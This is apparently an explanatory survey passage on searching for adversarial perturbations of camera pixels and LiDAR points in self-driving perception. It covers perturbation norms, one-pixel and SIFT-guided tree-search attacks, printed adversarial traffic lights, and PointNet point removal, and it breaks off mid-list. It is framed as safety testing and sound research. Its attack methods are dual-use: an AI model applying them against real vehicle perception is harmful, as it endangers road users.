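# Searching for failures in driving perception by perturbing LiDAR points and image pixels

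## How cars perceive with LiDAR and cameras, and what it means to search for a failure

A self-driving car's perception system is software that turns sensor data into a list of nearby objects, their tracks (positions over time) and their predicted paths. Its main inputs are camera images and point clouds from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Neural networks do much of this processing, and a small, well-chosen change to an input can make their output wrong. Szegedy and colleagues first described such inputs, called adversarial examples, for image classifiers, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early explanation of why they exist. In a car, the wrong output may be a missed pedestrian, a vehicle placed in the wrong lane or an obstacle that is not there. Researchers search for such changes to find them before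 an attacker exploits them or bad weather causes them.

### From a laser pulse to a predicted path

The experiments repeatedly use two public collections of recorded drives. *Are We Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Geiger and colleagues, 2012) introduced KITTI, a set of camera and LiDAR recordings with more than 200,000 3D object annotations. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) introduced a larger dataset of the same name, with 1,000 annotated 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore. *OmniScene* (2025) still treats nuScenes as a standard benchmark.

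A camera image is a fixed-size grid of pixels. Each of the six nuScenes cameras produces images of 1600 × 900 pixels, or 1.44 million, and each pixel holds three colour values, typically whole numbers from 0 to 255. The image has detailed texture and colour but no distances, so software has to estimate them. In *Navigating Threats*, Guesmi and Shafique (2024) attribute the poor 3D localisation of camera-based systems to this estimation step.

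A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Light takes about 267 nanoseconds to reach an object 40 m away and return. The delay gives the distance and the beam's direction gives two angles, which together determine a point's x, y and z coordinates. Some sensors also record the strength of the echo as a fourth value. The resulting point cloud has no grid structure or meaningful order, as Kim and Kaur (2024) explain in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*. Where a surface absorbs the light or lets it through, the cloud has no point, and the gap looks the same as empty space.

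Point clouds are also sparse. The nuScenes LiDAR has 32 beams that cover 40 degrees vertically. It turns 20 times per second and records up to 1.4 million points per second, so one rotation yields at most 70,000 points. If the beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are about 90 cm apart at a distance of 40 m, and perhaps two of them hit a cyclist there. Caesar and colleagues count up to 12,000 LiDAR points on an annotated object at 3 m and no more than about 100 at 80 m.

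In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) tested a chain of three modules that is often used as a baseline on nuScenes. The chain is an example of how a scan is processed.

1. The detector, PointPillars, groups the points into vertical columns, runs a neural network over them and returns 3D boxes, each with a position, a size, a heading, a class and a confidence score.
2. The tracker, AB3DMOT, links these boxes to the objects of earlier scans. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts where each object should be now and corrects the prediction with the new measurement. A track can therefore outlast a scan in which the detector finds nothing.
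3. The predictor, CoverNet, rates a fixed set of candidate trajectories for each moving vehicle and returns the most likely ones.

Planning and control software then acts on the result. Errors can grow along the way. For example, a box with the wrong heading may lead to a predicted path in the wrong direction. Delecki and colleagues therefore argue that checking each module alone is not enough. Many advanced systems also add sensor fusion, in which separate networks process the images and the point cloud, and another network or a set of fixed rules combines their results. According to Guesmi and Shafique, such designs assume that at least one sensor is reliable at any moment.

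A search also needs a failure criterion. Under one common rule, a proposed box counts as a detection if its confidence and its overlap with the annotated box (the shared volume divided by the combined volume) each exceed a set threshold. The nuScenes benchmark instead uses the ground distance between the two centres, because a small offset reduces the overlap to zero for something as narrow as a pedestrian. A pedestrian's box that is 70 cm off may therefore count as a miss under the overlap rule and as a hit under nuScenes' 1 m threshold. For tracking, Delecki and colleagues declared a failure when the estimated position was more than 2 m off or the track was lost. For prediction, they declared one when the end of the predicted path was more than 15 m from the end of the true path. They would leave manufacturers and policy makers to set the thresholds used in practice.

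### Changing the data and measuring the change

A perturbation can alter pixels, or it can shift, remove or add LiDAR points. The four kinds call for different measures of size.

| Change | Perturbed input | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels altered | Same grid, new values | L0, L2, L-infinity |
| Points shifted | Each point pᵢ becomes pᵢ + δᵢ | L2 over the whole cloud, or a cap on each point's displacement |
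| Points removed | A subset of the original cloud | Number of points removed |
| Points added | The original cloud plus a set of new points | Number of points added, Hausdorff distance, Chamfer measure |

The three norms in the first row are standard for images. Carlini and Wagner (2016) built an attack for each in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. L-infinity is the largest single change, so a bound on it sets the same limit on every pixel's change but doesn't restrict how many pixels can change.

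L-infinity suits images because they are stored at limited precision. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier ought to ignore any perturbation that stays below this precision everywhere. But they also showed that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by ε·m·n. This grows with the number of inputs, while the largest change to any input stays at ε. A nuScenes image has 4.32 million colour values. Shifting each by 1/255 can move a linear model's output as far as moving about 17,000 values of average weight across their full range, yet a viewer would not notice the change.

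Counting changed pixels is a reasonable alternative. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) describes a study in which nearly all of 349 participants still recognised images with fewer than 5.61% of the pixels changed. The images came from MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contain very small pictures, so the percentage may not apply to a road scene.

The case for counting is stronger with point clouds. An Lp norm compares two inputs element by element, so both must have the same number of elements, but clouds gain and lose points. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) raised this difficulty in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, added that nudging every point in its own direction can destroy the shape that makes the object recognisable, whereas changing a few points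 leaves the rest of the surface intact. Real sensors also routinely miss points.

A cap on displacement still makes sense when points only shift. The nuScenes LiDAR is accurate to ±2 cm, so a smaller shift falls within the sensor's own error, much as a change below 1/255 is too small for an 8-bit image to record. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) limits each point's displacement in this way, but such a cap does not apply to points that are removed or added.

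The number of added points also doesn't show how conspicuous they are, since a point on a car's door is harder to notice than one floating above its roof. Xiang and colleagues therefore measured how far the new points lie from the original object. They took the squared distance from each new point to its nearest original neighbour. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these values, and the Chamfer measure is their average. If nine of ten new points sit exactly on existing ones and the tenth floats half a metre away, the Hausdorff distance is 0.25 m² and the Chamfer measure is 0.025 m². *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) still minimises the count. Its search starts from duplicates of existing points, which leave the network's output unchanged, and moves as few of them as possible.

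### The smallest failure and the most probable one

Let x be the original input, x′ the perturbed one and D a measure of the difference. The first version of the search problem is:

minimise D(x, x′), subject to x′ meeting the failure criterion.

Szegedy and colleagues used this form for images. Wicker and Kwiatkowska adapted it to missing data by searching for the smallest set of points whose removal from a point cloud changes the network's prediction.

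The second version replaces size with likelihood. It requires a probability model p that states how often each perturbation δ occurs in the real environment:

maximise p(δ), subject to the perturbed input meeting the failure criterion.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this most-likely failure analysis and places it between falsification, which accepts any failure, and estimating the total probability of failure.

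An invented scene shows how the two versions differ. Ten LiDAR points fall on a cyclist 40 m ahead, two on a reflective strip and eight on dark clothing and tyres. Points can only disappear, and the system fails if the detector returns no box for her. Suppose it fails exactly when both strip points are missing or three particular points on the rear wheel are missing, whichever other points are also missing.

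The smallest perturbation is then the loss of the two strip points. Whether it is also the most probable depends on p. In a demonstration on a single vehicle, Delecki and colleagues gave every point the same independent chance θ of vanishing. The probability of losing a given set of n points out of m is then θⁿ(1 − θ)ᵐ⁻ⁿ. They set θ = 0.1, so each additional lost point divides the probability by nine. The two-point failure is therefore nine times as likely as the three-point one, and the smallest failure is also the most probable.

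If the surfaces differ, a point on the bright strip might vanish with probability 0.01 and a point on dark material with probability 0.2. Losing exactly the two strip points then has probability 0.01² × 0.8⁸, or about 0.000017, which is about once in 60,000 scans. Losing exactly the three wheel points has probability 0.99² × 0.2³ × 0.8⁵, or about 0.0026, which is about once in 390 scans. The most probable failure is therefore roughly 150 times as likely as the smallest one, even though it removes more points.

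Neither answer gives the total risk. If other points can vanish too, the chance that at least one of the two cases occurs is about 0.0081 per scan, three times the probability of the most likely perturbation. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) raises this objection to falsification methods in general, noting that they tend to converge on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

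### Access, queries and the number of possibilities

Search methods differ in how much of the model they can inspect. A white-box method has the model's weights and architecture, so it can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel or point would affect the output, for all of them at once. A black-box method can only submit an input and read the result. Each such run is called a query, and the effort of a search is usually measured in queries. Corso and colleagues also count a system as a black box when its internals are available but too complex to reason about. Keeping a model's internals secret doesn't fully protect it, because an attacker can use queries to train a substitute, attack the substitute with white-box methods and transfer the result to the original model. Carlini and Wagner cite this route in defence of assuming full access.

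Brute force would be enough for the cyclist. Ten points have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, including the unperturbed cloud. Testing removals in order of size finds the smallest failure within 55 queries (the ten single points, then the 45 pairs). Testing them in order of probability finds the most likely failure within 92 queries.

The approach quickly becomes impractical as n grows, because a cloud of n points has 2ⁿ subsets. An object with 100 points has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, and a computer running a million queries per second would need about 40 quadrillion years to try them all. Restricting the search to small removals still leaves many possibilities. There are 75 million ways to remove five points from 100, and a KITTI scan, which has about 100,000 points according to the dataset's *raw data* page, contains five billion pairs. In a nuScenes image, there are about 24 trillion possible changes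 to a single pixel. Shifted and added points can take any position in space, so there is no natural list to work through.

Practical searches therefore sample a tiny part of the space and use earlier results to choose the next query. Monte Carlo tree search directs more queries to sequences of changes that have worked well, and genetic algorithms recombine the best candidates found so far. Delecki and colleagues ran their tree search for at most 2,000 iterations per scene.

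Such budgets limit what a result can prove. If removing three points causes a failure, then three is an upper bound on the fewest removals needed to cause one. To show that no smaller perturbation causes a failure, a method must rule them all out by exhaustive testing or mathematical proof. Wicker and Kwiatkowska reserve the word "verification" for methods with such guarantees and call the others heuristic. If a heuristic search finds no failure, the model may be robust or the search may have missed one.

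### Attacks and safety tests

A security researcher and a safety engineer can run the same search on the cyclist and rank its results in opposite order. The security researcher assumes that an attacker chooses the input. The two strip points vanish together, with or without others, in only one scan out of 10,000, but that rarity offers no protection against an attacker who can suppress two chosen echoes. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that their own adversarial examples are unlikely to occur naturally. The security researcher cares whether the attacker can produce the change in the physical world and how much access to the model that takes. Digital experiments often don't establish whether an attack is physically possible. Xiang and colleagues achieved a 100% success rate with scattered added points but conceded in a footnote that they did not yet know how to carry out the attack outside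 the computer.

For the safety engineer, natural causes determine which points are perturbed, so the wheel points deserve attention first. The length of a failure also matters, because a tracker can bridge a single missed scan. With 20 scans per second and a failure probability of 0.0081 per scan, the detector would miss the cyclist about every six seconds. It would miss her three times in a row about once in 26 hours of following her if the scans were independent. But rain, spray or dirt on the sensor lasts from one scan to the next, so long gaps could be far more common.

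A safety test can be no more reliable than its probability model, which has to come from expert knowledge or measured data. Delecki and colleagues took theirs from a physics-based simulation of rain, which removes LiDAR points, adds range noise and creates false echoes from drops in the air. They excluded any vehicle that already met the failure criterion in the unperturbed recording, so they counted only errors caused by the simulated rain.

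## Searching image pixels, 2013 to 2018

The first adversarial examples came from white-box methods. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues used the standard optimiser L-BFGS to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's error measured against a wrong class they had chosen. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the optimisation with a single step that moves every colour value by ε in the direction that raises the network's error. Later versions repeated smaller steps and clipped the result so that no value moved by more than ε in total. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses gradients to score how strongly each pixel affects the output, then changes the highest-scoring pixels first. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, usually shortened to CW, needed fewer changes than JSMA and became the standard comparison.

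A company that tests a supplier's perception software may not have the weights that these methods require, and some networks aren't differentiable. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) gave another reason to do without gradients. Earlier work had found that some adversarial examples transfer between networks even though the networks' gradients point in nearly unrelated directions. Wicker et al. inferred that such examples may depend more on the image than on any one network's gradient.

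### Random and evolutionary search

The smallest possible L0 perturbation changes one pixel. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched for it with differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm. Each candidate specifies a pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates and makes 400 children in every generation. The method's usual formula makes each child by adding half the difference between two candidates to a third. (The paper prints a sum in place of the difference.) Each child competes only with the parent that has the same index, and the survivor is the one that gives the target class a higher probability or, in an untargeted attack, the true class a lower one. This pairing keeps the population diverse, because one good candidate can't displace all the others.

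A run of at most 100 generations needs about 40,000 queries. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has about 17 billion one-pixel variants, so the search tests about one in 425,000 of them. It still changed the predicted class of 64 to 73% of images on three networks. Those images came from Kaggle's version of the CIFAR-10 test set, which contains blurred, rotated and noisy pictures. The rate was 23 to 35% on the original CIFAR-10 images and 16% on larger ImageNet pictures. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) used a stricter definition of success, counting only images that the network had classified correctly beforehand. It also cautioned that a network vulnerable to ordinary attacks may resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa.

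SimBA, which Guo and colleagues published in 2019, keeps a single candidate image rather than a population. It draws one direction at random from a fixed set, such as the individual colour values or a set of wave patterns, and adds a small step ε in that direction. If the probability of the correct class falls, SimBA keeps the step. If not, it tries the opposite step, then moves on to the next direction if that fails too. Each direction therefore takes one or two queries. The directions are at right angles to one another and never repeat, so T accepted steps produce an L2 change of at most ε√T. A hundred steps of 0.2, for example, produce a change of at most 2, compared with 20 if they all went in the same direction.

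Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, appeared the same year and changes contiguous patches of pixels. Its L-infinity version starts from vertical stripes in which every colour value is shifted up or down by the maximum allowed amount, ε. It then picks a square at a random position, randomly chooses whether to shift each colour channel inside it up or down by ε, and keeps the change if it lowers the correct class's score relative to the highest-scoring other class. The squares start large and shrink on a set schedule. Later work used both methods as baselines for attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which aimed to use fewer queries.

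### A game over image features

Wicker and colleagues used the picture itself to decide where to search. Their method starts with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), an older computer-vision algorithm that uses no neural network. SIFT blurs the image by increasing amounts, subtracts neighbouring versions from each other and looks for spots that are lighter or darker than all their neighbours in position and degree of blur. It then halves the resolution and repeats. This produces a list of keypoints, each with a position, a size and a response strength, which reflects how persistently the spot appears across scales. The same keypoints tend to reappear when the picture is rotated or resized.

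The method centres a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution on each keypoint, with the keypoint's size as its standard deviation, and weights it by the keypoint's share of the total response strength. The resulting Gaussian mixture gives every pixel some chance of selection, with a higher chance in conspicuous parts of the image. If a picture of a traffic light has three keypoints with response strengths of 6, 3 and 1, the search starts near the first 60% of the time, near the second 30% and near the third 10%. If the first keypoint has a size of four pixels, about two thirds of the draws around it land within four pixels of its centre horizontally.

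The search is a two-player game. Player I picks a keypoint, then Player II picks one or more pixels near it and either raises or lowers their values by a step τ. The altered image is the next state. Play ends when the network assigns the image to the target class (or to any wrong class, in an untargeted search) or when the distance to the original exceeds a limit d. The reward is 1 divided by the distance to the original, so an adversarial example with five changes receives 0.2 and one with ten receives 0.1. A run that exceeds the limit without success still receives a reward, but it is below 1/d and so smaller than the reward for any success.

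Player I always tries to maximise the reward. Player II can cooperate, oppose or act as "nature", drawing pixels from the Gaussian mixture and instructions at random. When both players cooperate, the game is a single search with decisions made in two stages. This helps because choosing among a few dozen keypoints is far easier than choosing among thousands of pixels. When Player II opposes, the game measures how far the image can move before even a badly chosen sequence of changes produces an error. Wicker and colleagues call the range between the cooperative and opposing results a severity interval.

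In their experiments, player II cooperated and changed one pixel per move. To simplify the instruction, they had each move set the pixel's values to their upper or lower limit instead of changing them by τ. The game is still far too large to solve exactly. They estimate that it has roughly 1,000²⁰ states for MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and 50,000¹⁰⁰ for ImageNet.

### How the tree search explores the game

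Monte Carlo tree search builds only the promising part of the game tree for such a game. The root is the original image, each branch is a move, and each node stores the number of runs that passed through it and their total reward. The search repeats four steps.

*Selection* starts at the root and follows existing branches to a leaf. At each node it compares the children by their upper confidence bound:

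mean reward + √(2 ln n / nⱼ),

where n is the number of visits to the parent and nⱼ the number of visits to child j. The first term favours moves that have paid off and the second favours moves that the search has rarely tried. Suppose 20 runs have passed through the root of the traffic-light tree:

| Keypoint | Visits | Mean reward | Bonus for rarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
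| B | 6 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 1.73 | 1.83 |

Keypoint C comes next, although it has the lowest mean reward, because two runs are too few to dismiss it.

*Expansion* adds the leaf's possible next moves to the tree. If the leaf is keypoint C, these moves are the pixels near it and the instructions for changing them.

*Simulation* continues the game from each new node to the end with random moves. Player I draws keypoints according to their response strength, and player II draws pixels from the mixture. The tree records only the final reward, not these moves. If the network's output changes after five altered values, the reward is 0.2.

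*Backpropagation* adds that reward, 0.2, to the total of every node on the path back to the root, and adds 1 to each node's visit count. Keypoint C now has three visits and a mean reward of 0.13. Its score drops to about 1.56, which is still the highest of the three, so the next run starts there too.

After a set time, the root's child with the best mean reward becomes the new root, and the search continues from there. A user can stop the search at any point and take the best example found so far. Wicker and colleagues also stopped the search when 10 or 20 iterations in a row brought no improvement.

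The rewards in this game are small compared with the bonus. If the search visited three keypoints equally often, the bonus would stay above 0.2 until about 1,000 runs had passed through the root. Early in a search, the SIFT weights that steer the random play therefore probably matter more than the accumulated rewards.

### Comparisons with white-box attacks

Wicker and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with a limit of one minute per image. They took the figures for CW and JSMA from Carlini and Wagner's paper rather than running those attacks themselves. A year later, Wu, Wicker and colleagues introduced a new tool, DeepGame, in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018). They ran all the tools on the same newly trained networks, with a limit of ten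 minutes.

| Average L0 distance | MNIST, 2017 | CIFAR-10, 2017 | MNIST, 2018 | CIFAR-10, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-guided game | 14.1 | 9 | 27.96 | 9.19 |
| CW | 8.5 | 5.8 | 7.07 | 3.52 |
| JSMA | 17 to 20 | 20 to 25 | 33.86 | 19.61 |
| DeepGame | – | – | 6.11 | 2.86 |

The 2017 figures for CIFAR-10 are in different units. CW's 5.8 is a number of pixels, while the others are numbers of single colour values, of which each pixel has three. CW's result is therefore between 5.8 and 17.4 colour values, so the game's 9 could be better or worse. MNIST images are grey-scale, so their figures can be compared directly, and CW's result was clearly better.

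The game did worse in the 2018 comparison, which counts pixels throughout. It needed about four times as many changes as CW on MNIST and 2.6 times as many on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues excluded images that the network had misclassified from the start, since some tools score them as distance zero. This exclusion can explain almost none of the rise from 14.1 to 27.96, because the 2017 MNIST network was more than 99% accurate. The new networks may have been harder to attack. DeepGame beat CW on both datasets, but it did so without SIFT or Monte Carlo tree search. In this test, it grouped pixels by how sensitive the network's output was to each of them and explored the groups with a variant of A*, a best-first search. The evidence therefore shows that black-box search guided by SIFT works without access to the network, but not that it finds the smallest perturbations.

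### Traffic lights

The experiment closest to driving used images from a competition run by Nexar, a dashboard-camera company. The task was to label each image as showing a red light, a green light or no light. Wicker and colleagues used 1,000 images to attack the winning network, which was more than 90% accurate. Each image has 112 × 112 pixels, or 37,632 colour values. Changing an average of 4.85 of these values, less than two pixels' worth, altered the network's answer. The search took 0.303 seconds per image. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence.

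They then searched for changes that would produce the answer "green". Half of the 1,000 images already had that label. The search succeeded on all of the other 500, with an average L0 of 3.23, and took 0.21 seconds per image. Some of those 500 may have shown no traffic light, so this does not mean that 500 red lights were classified as green.

The two averages also suggest that making the network wrongly answer green, the more dangerous error at a junction, took about half as many changes as making it miss a green light. A search for any wrong answer should need no more changes than a search for one particular wrong answer. If the former needed at most 3.23 changes on the images not labelled green, it must have needed about 6.5 on those that were.

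These numbers come from small images and a small network, the Nexar winner, which has three convolutional layers. On VGG16, a much larger network for ImageNet, the published examples took far more manipulations, with 113 for a shark, 143 for a crutch and 287 for a pinwheel. Each pixel also covers more of the scene in a smaller image. Shrinking a 1600 × 900 camera frame to 112 × 112 would make each remaining pixel represent about 115 of the original ones. Wicker and colleagues call such cases somewhat artificial, because a car's controller would also use other sensors.

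### What the guarantee requires

Wicker and colleagues also tried to use an unsuccessful search to prove that a network is safe. They gave conditions under which checking a finite grid of images is enough. The grid contains every image whose values differ from the original by whole multiples of the step τ. If the tree search explores the whole game with a cooperating player II, it finds the closest adversarial example on the grid. The proof must also rule out adversarial examples between the grid images.

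For this they assume that the network is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its confidence can change only so fast. If the Lipschitz constant is ħ, moving the image by a distance r changes the confidence in a class by at most ħ·r. They measure distance with the L1 norm, the sum of the changes to all values. They also define a confidence gap ℓ. For any two images that the network puts in different classes, take the difference in its confidence in the first image's class. The gap is the smallest such difference. Their theorem requires

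τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ.

Suppose the gap is 0.2 and the constant is 40. A change of class needs a change in confidence of at least 0.2, so the image has to move by at least 0.2/40 = 0.005. The step may be at most twice that distance, or 0.01. If every image lies within half a step of a grid image, and the network classifies all grid images correctly, there are no adversarial examples between them.

A Lipschitz network's confidence changes continuously, so images with different labels can have almost the same confidence. Suppose a network with two classes is 50.1% confident in "red" for one image and 49.9% for a near neighbour. The labels differ, but the confidence gap is only 0.002, which shrinks the permitted step from 0.01 to 0.0001. Pairs closer to the decision boundary have smaller gaps, and the minimum over all possible images is zero. No positive step therefore satisfies the condition, unless the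 network gives every image the same class and there is nothing to verify. Images stored with 8 bits per value form a finite set, so their minimum gap can be positive, but finding it would require comparing all possible images.

Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating the gap from the training and test images. The smallest gap in a sample cannot be smaller than the true one, so any error is in the unsafe direction. With the estimate of 0.2, the same two-class network could be 51% confident in the correct class for a grid image. Moving that image by 0.0025, well within half a step, can lower that confidence to 41%, creating an adversarial example that the grid search never visits. With an estimated gap, even a complete search establishes only that the grid images themselves are classified correctly.

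Wu and colleagues still obtained a weaker, local guarantee by replacing the global gap with the margin at each grid image, which is the network's confidence in its chosen class minus its confidence in the runner-up. Computing the margin takes only one query. Dividing it by the sum of the two classes' Lipschitz constants gives a radius within which the class can't change. If both constants are 40, an image with confidences of 90% and 10% has a safe radius of 0.8/80 = 0.01. For the image at 51% and 49%, the radius is 0.00025.

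Their theorem also requires these safe zones to cover the whole neighbourhood of the original image. Apart from exact ties, this is possible only if the neighbourhood contains no decision boundary. Meeting the condition proves that the neighbourhood is safe, but the theorem can't be used to measure the distance to an adversarial example in a neighbourhood that contains one.

Wu and colleagues also corrected a geometric error in the 2017 proof, which assumes that every image lies within τ/2 of a grid image in the L1 norm. The L1 norm adds up the distances for all the values in an image, so the assumption holds only for an image with a single value. An MNIST image has 784 values, so with τ = 0.01 the centre of a grid cell is 784 × 0.005 = 3.92 away from the nearest grid image. Reducing that distance to 0.005 would require a τ of about 0.000013, some 300 times finer than the precision of an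 8-bit image.

On one MNIST digit, Wu and colleagues proved that no adversarial example existed within an L2 distance of 0.012, and their search found one at 2.84. The nearest adversarial example could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 230. Each further improvement to the lower bound took minutes at first, then hours.

These guarantees do not cover the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic-light results above. Those results are L0 distances, and Wu and colleagues state that their guarantees do not extend to L0. The 2017 experiments also set pixels to their minimum or maximum values instead of moving along a fine grid.

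### Do such examples survive on the road?

A few months before the feature-guided method appeared, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that pixel perturbations pose little danger to cars. A moving camera captures a sign from many distances and angles, and a perturbation that works at one distance tends to fail at others. Even if the sign is misclassified in a few frames, a majority vote over recent frames should still give the right answer.

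They photographed stop signs from a car and perturbed the pictures with three white-box attacks on the object detector YOLO. They then printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Because the prints were much smaller than real signs, these distances correspond to a few metres on the road.

| Printed sign | Detection rate at 0.5 m | Detection rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
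| Unperturbed | 65% | 28% |
| One gradient step | 57% | 29% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 m, two of the attacks roughly halved the detection rate. At 1.5 m the effect was gone, but the detector also missed 72% of the unperturbed signs, so an attack could do little to lower the rate further. Lu and colleagues expected a majority vote across frames to work because a car collects many correct frames as it approaches, but at a detection rate of 28%, the missed frames would outvote the correct ones even for an unperturbed sign.

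Lu and colleagues also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. On one drive, the detector mistook a perturbed sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it correctly in all the others. They acknowledged that they had barely tested changes of angle and that their attack was not ideal, because it disturbed every output of the detector instead of only the stop-sign score. Contrary to the general pattern, perturbations computed with one gradient step against a separate sign classifier worked better from further away, cutting the detection rate from 30% to 7% at 1.5 m. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the coarser patterns of these perturbations, which remain visible at a distance.

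In reply, Wicker and colleagues photographed traffic lights in Oxford and searched for adversarial versions that YOLO would mislabel. They printed one and photographed it from several angles and distances. The detector still labelled the lights as ovens, microwaves or television screens. They attributed these persistent errors to SIFT, whose keypoints don't depend on scale or rotation.

One printed picture refutes the claim that no such example can survive a change of view. It is weak evidence of how often such examples survive, since the reply gives no success rates and includes no drive past the object. The explanation is also incomplete, because even if SIFT finds the same keypoint in a smaller picture, a neural network may respond differently to the altered pixels there. The example may instead survive because pixels pushed to their extreme values remain visible in a photograph where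 fine patterns blur, which would agree with what Lu and colleagues saw in their coarser perturbations.

In December 2017 the objectors themselves showed that such perturbations exist. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented perturbations that worked across video sequences and on physical objects, against both YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, but they had to be large. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reported that object tracking, which combines frames, makes attacks harder but that carefully built examples still succeed. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025), a review of a decade of this research, still describes adversarial perturbations as a huge risk for automated driving.

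### Searching over scenes instead of pixels

Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem argued in *SADA* (2020, first circulated in 2018) that pixel perturbations are less likely to occur naturally than changes in viewpoint, lighting or street layout. They therefore searched over the settings of a simulated scene instead of pixels.

For object detection, they rendered 3D models of 12 classes, including cars, trucks and bicycles, and varied eight settings, such as the camera's distance and angle and the direction of the light. They counted YOLOv3 as failing when its confidence in the correct class was 0.3 or less. For each class, they rendered 20,000 random scenes and kept the 100 with the lowest confidence. They then trained a generative adversarial network on the settings of those 100 scenes. In this kind of network, a generator learns to produce samples that a second network can't distinguish from the training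 examples. The trained generator produces settings for new scenes that resemble the known failures, so the search finds a range of failures instead of one.

The detector failed on 45.7% of random scenes, averaged over the classes. It failed on 74.5% of the generator's scenes, and on 80.5% after a second round that added the generator's own proposals to the training pool. The most difficult views were from above, towards the front or rear of an object. When a toy car was photographed from one of these angles under a desk lamp, the detector gave it the same wrong label as the rendered version.

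In the driving simulator CARLA, Hamdi and colleagues varied only the weather and the height and tilt of the car's camera. A trained driving network failed in 8% of straight drives and 48% of longer routes under random settings, and in 100% of both under settings chosen by the generator. But with only three settings to search, a standard regression model did equally well. Weather mattered least, and the network failed mainly because of small shifts in the camera's position, which could arise when a company installs the same software in a different vehicle.

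That finding is more useful to an engineer than a list of altered pixels because it identifies a cause that someone can fix. However, the search over scenes doesn't show how likely the failures are in real driving. Hamdi and colleagues drew their settings uniformly from fixed ranges, so a steep view from above counted as much as the view from behind another car in traffic. Identifying which failures a car will meet would require a probability model of real viewpoints, lighting and camera positions.

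## Removing and shifting points in scans of single objects, 2019

In 2019, two major computer-vision conferences published three attacks on neural networks that classify point clouds. Wicker and Kwiatkowska searched for the fewest points whose removal changes the network's output. Xiang and colleagues shifted and added points. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, used gradients to choose which points to remove. Each network receives the points of one object and outputs its class, so it doesn't have to find the object in a scene. All three groups attacked PointNet, whose output depends on a minority of the points.

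### How PointNet and VoxNet summarise an object

In *PointNet*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) designed a network that accepts raw points in any order. It passes each point's coordinates through the same small network, which returns 1,024 values for that point. A step called max pooling then takes the maximum of each of these values across all the points, giving a single vector of 1,024 maxima however many points the cloud has. Fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer, turn this vector into a confidence for each class.

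In PointNet's basic design, a point influences the vector only if it supplies at least one of the maxima. Qi and colleagues call these points the critical set. There are at most 1,024 of them, and removing all the other points doesn't change the output. Adding points also has no effect if none of their values exceeds the current maximum. The full PointNet also has two small alignment networks, which use their own max pooling to compute a correction for the whole cloud, so a point that supplies a maximum only in those networks can still change the output.

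In ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed 3D objects, Wicker and Kwiatkowska counted about 450 to 500 critical points in a cloud of 2,048. When Qi and colleagues removed half of each cloud at random, PointNet's accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. Qi and colleagues attributed this to the critical set, but removing a random half usually removes about half of the critical points too. Accuracy probably fell so little because the next-highest value replaces each lost maximum, and a neighbouring point often has almost the same value.

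VoxNet, which Maturana and Scherer introduced in 2015, divides the space around the object into 32 × 32 × 32 voxels (small cubes) and estimates which of them are occupied. Two layers of filters scan this grid for local shapes. Max pooling then keeps the largest response within each block of 2 × 2 × 2 positions, whereas PointNet takes the maximum over the whole object. The layer sizes imply 6,912 pooled values, 32 for each of 216 positions. Every region of the grid therefore contributes to the answer, including the empty ones, and points in one region can't replace those missing from another. In Qi and colleagues' test, randomly removing half the points reduced VoxNet's accuracy from 86.3% to 46.0%.

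### Iterative Salience Occlusion, step by step

Wicker and Kwiatkowska's search method, Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), removes critical points until the network gives a wrong answer, then puts back as many as it can.

1. Start with the complete cloud.
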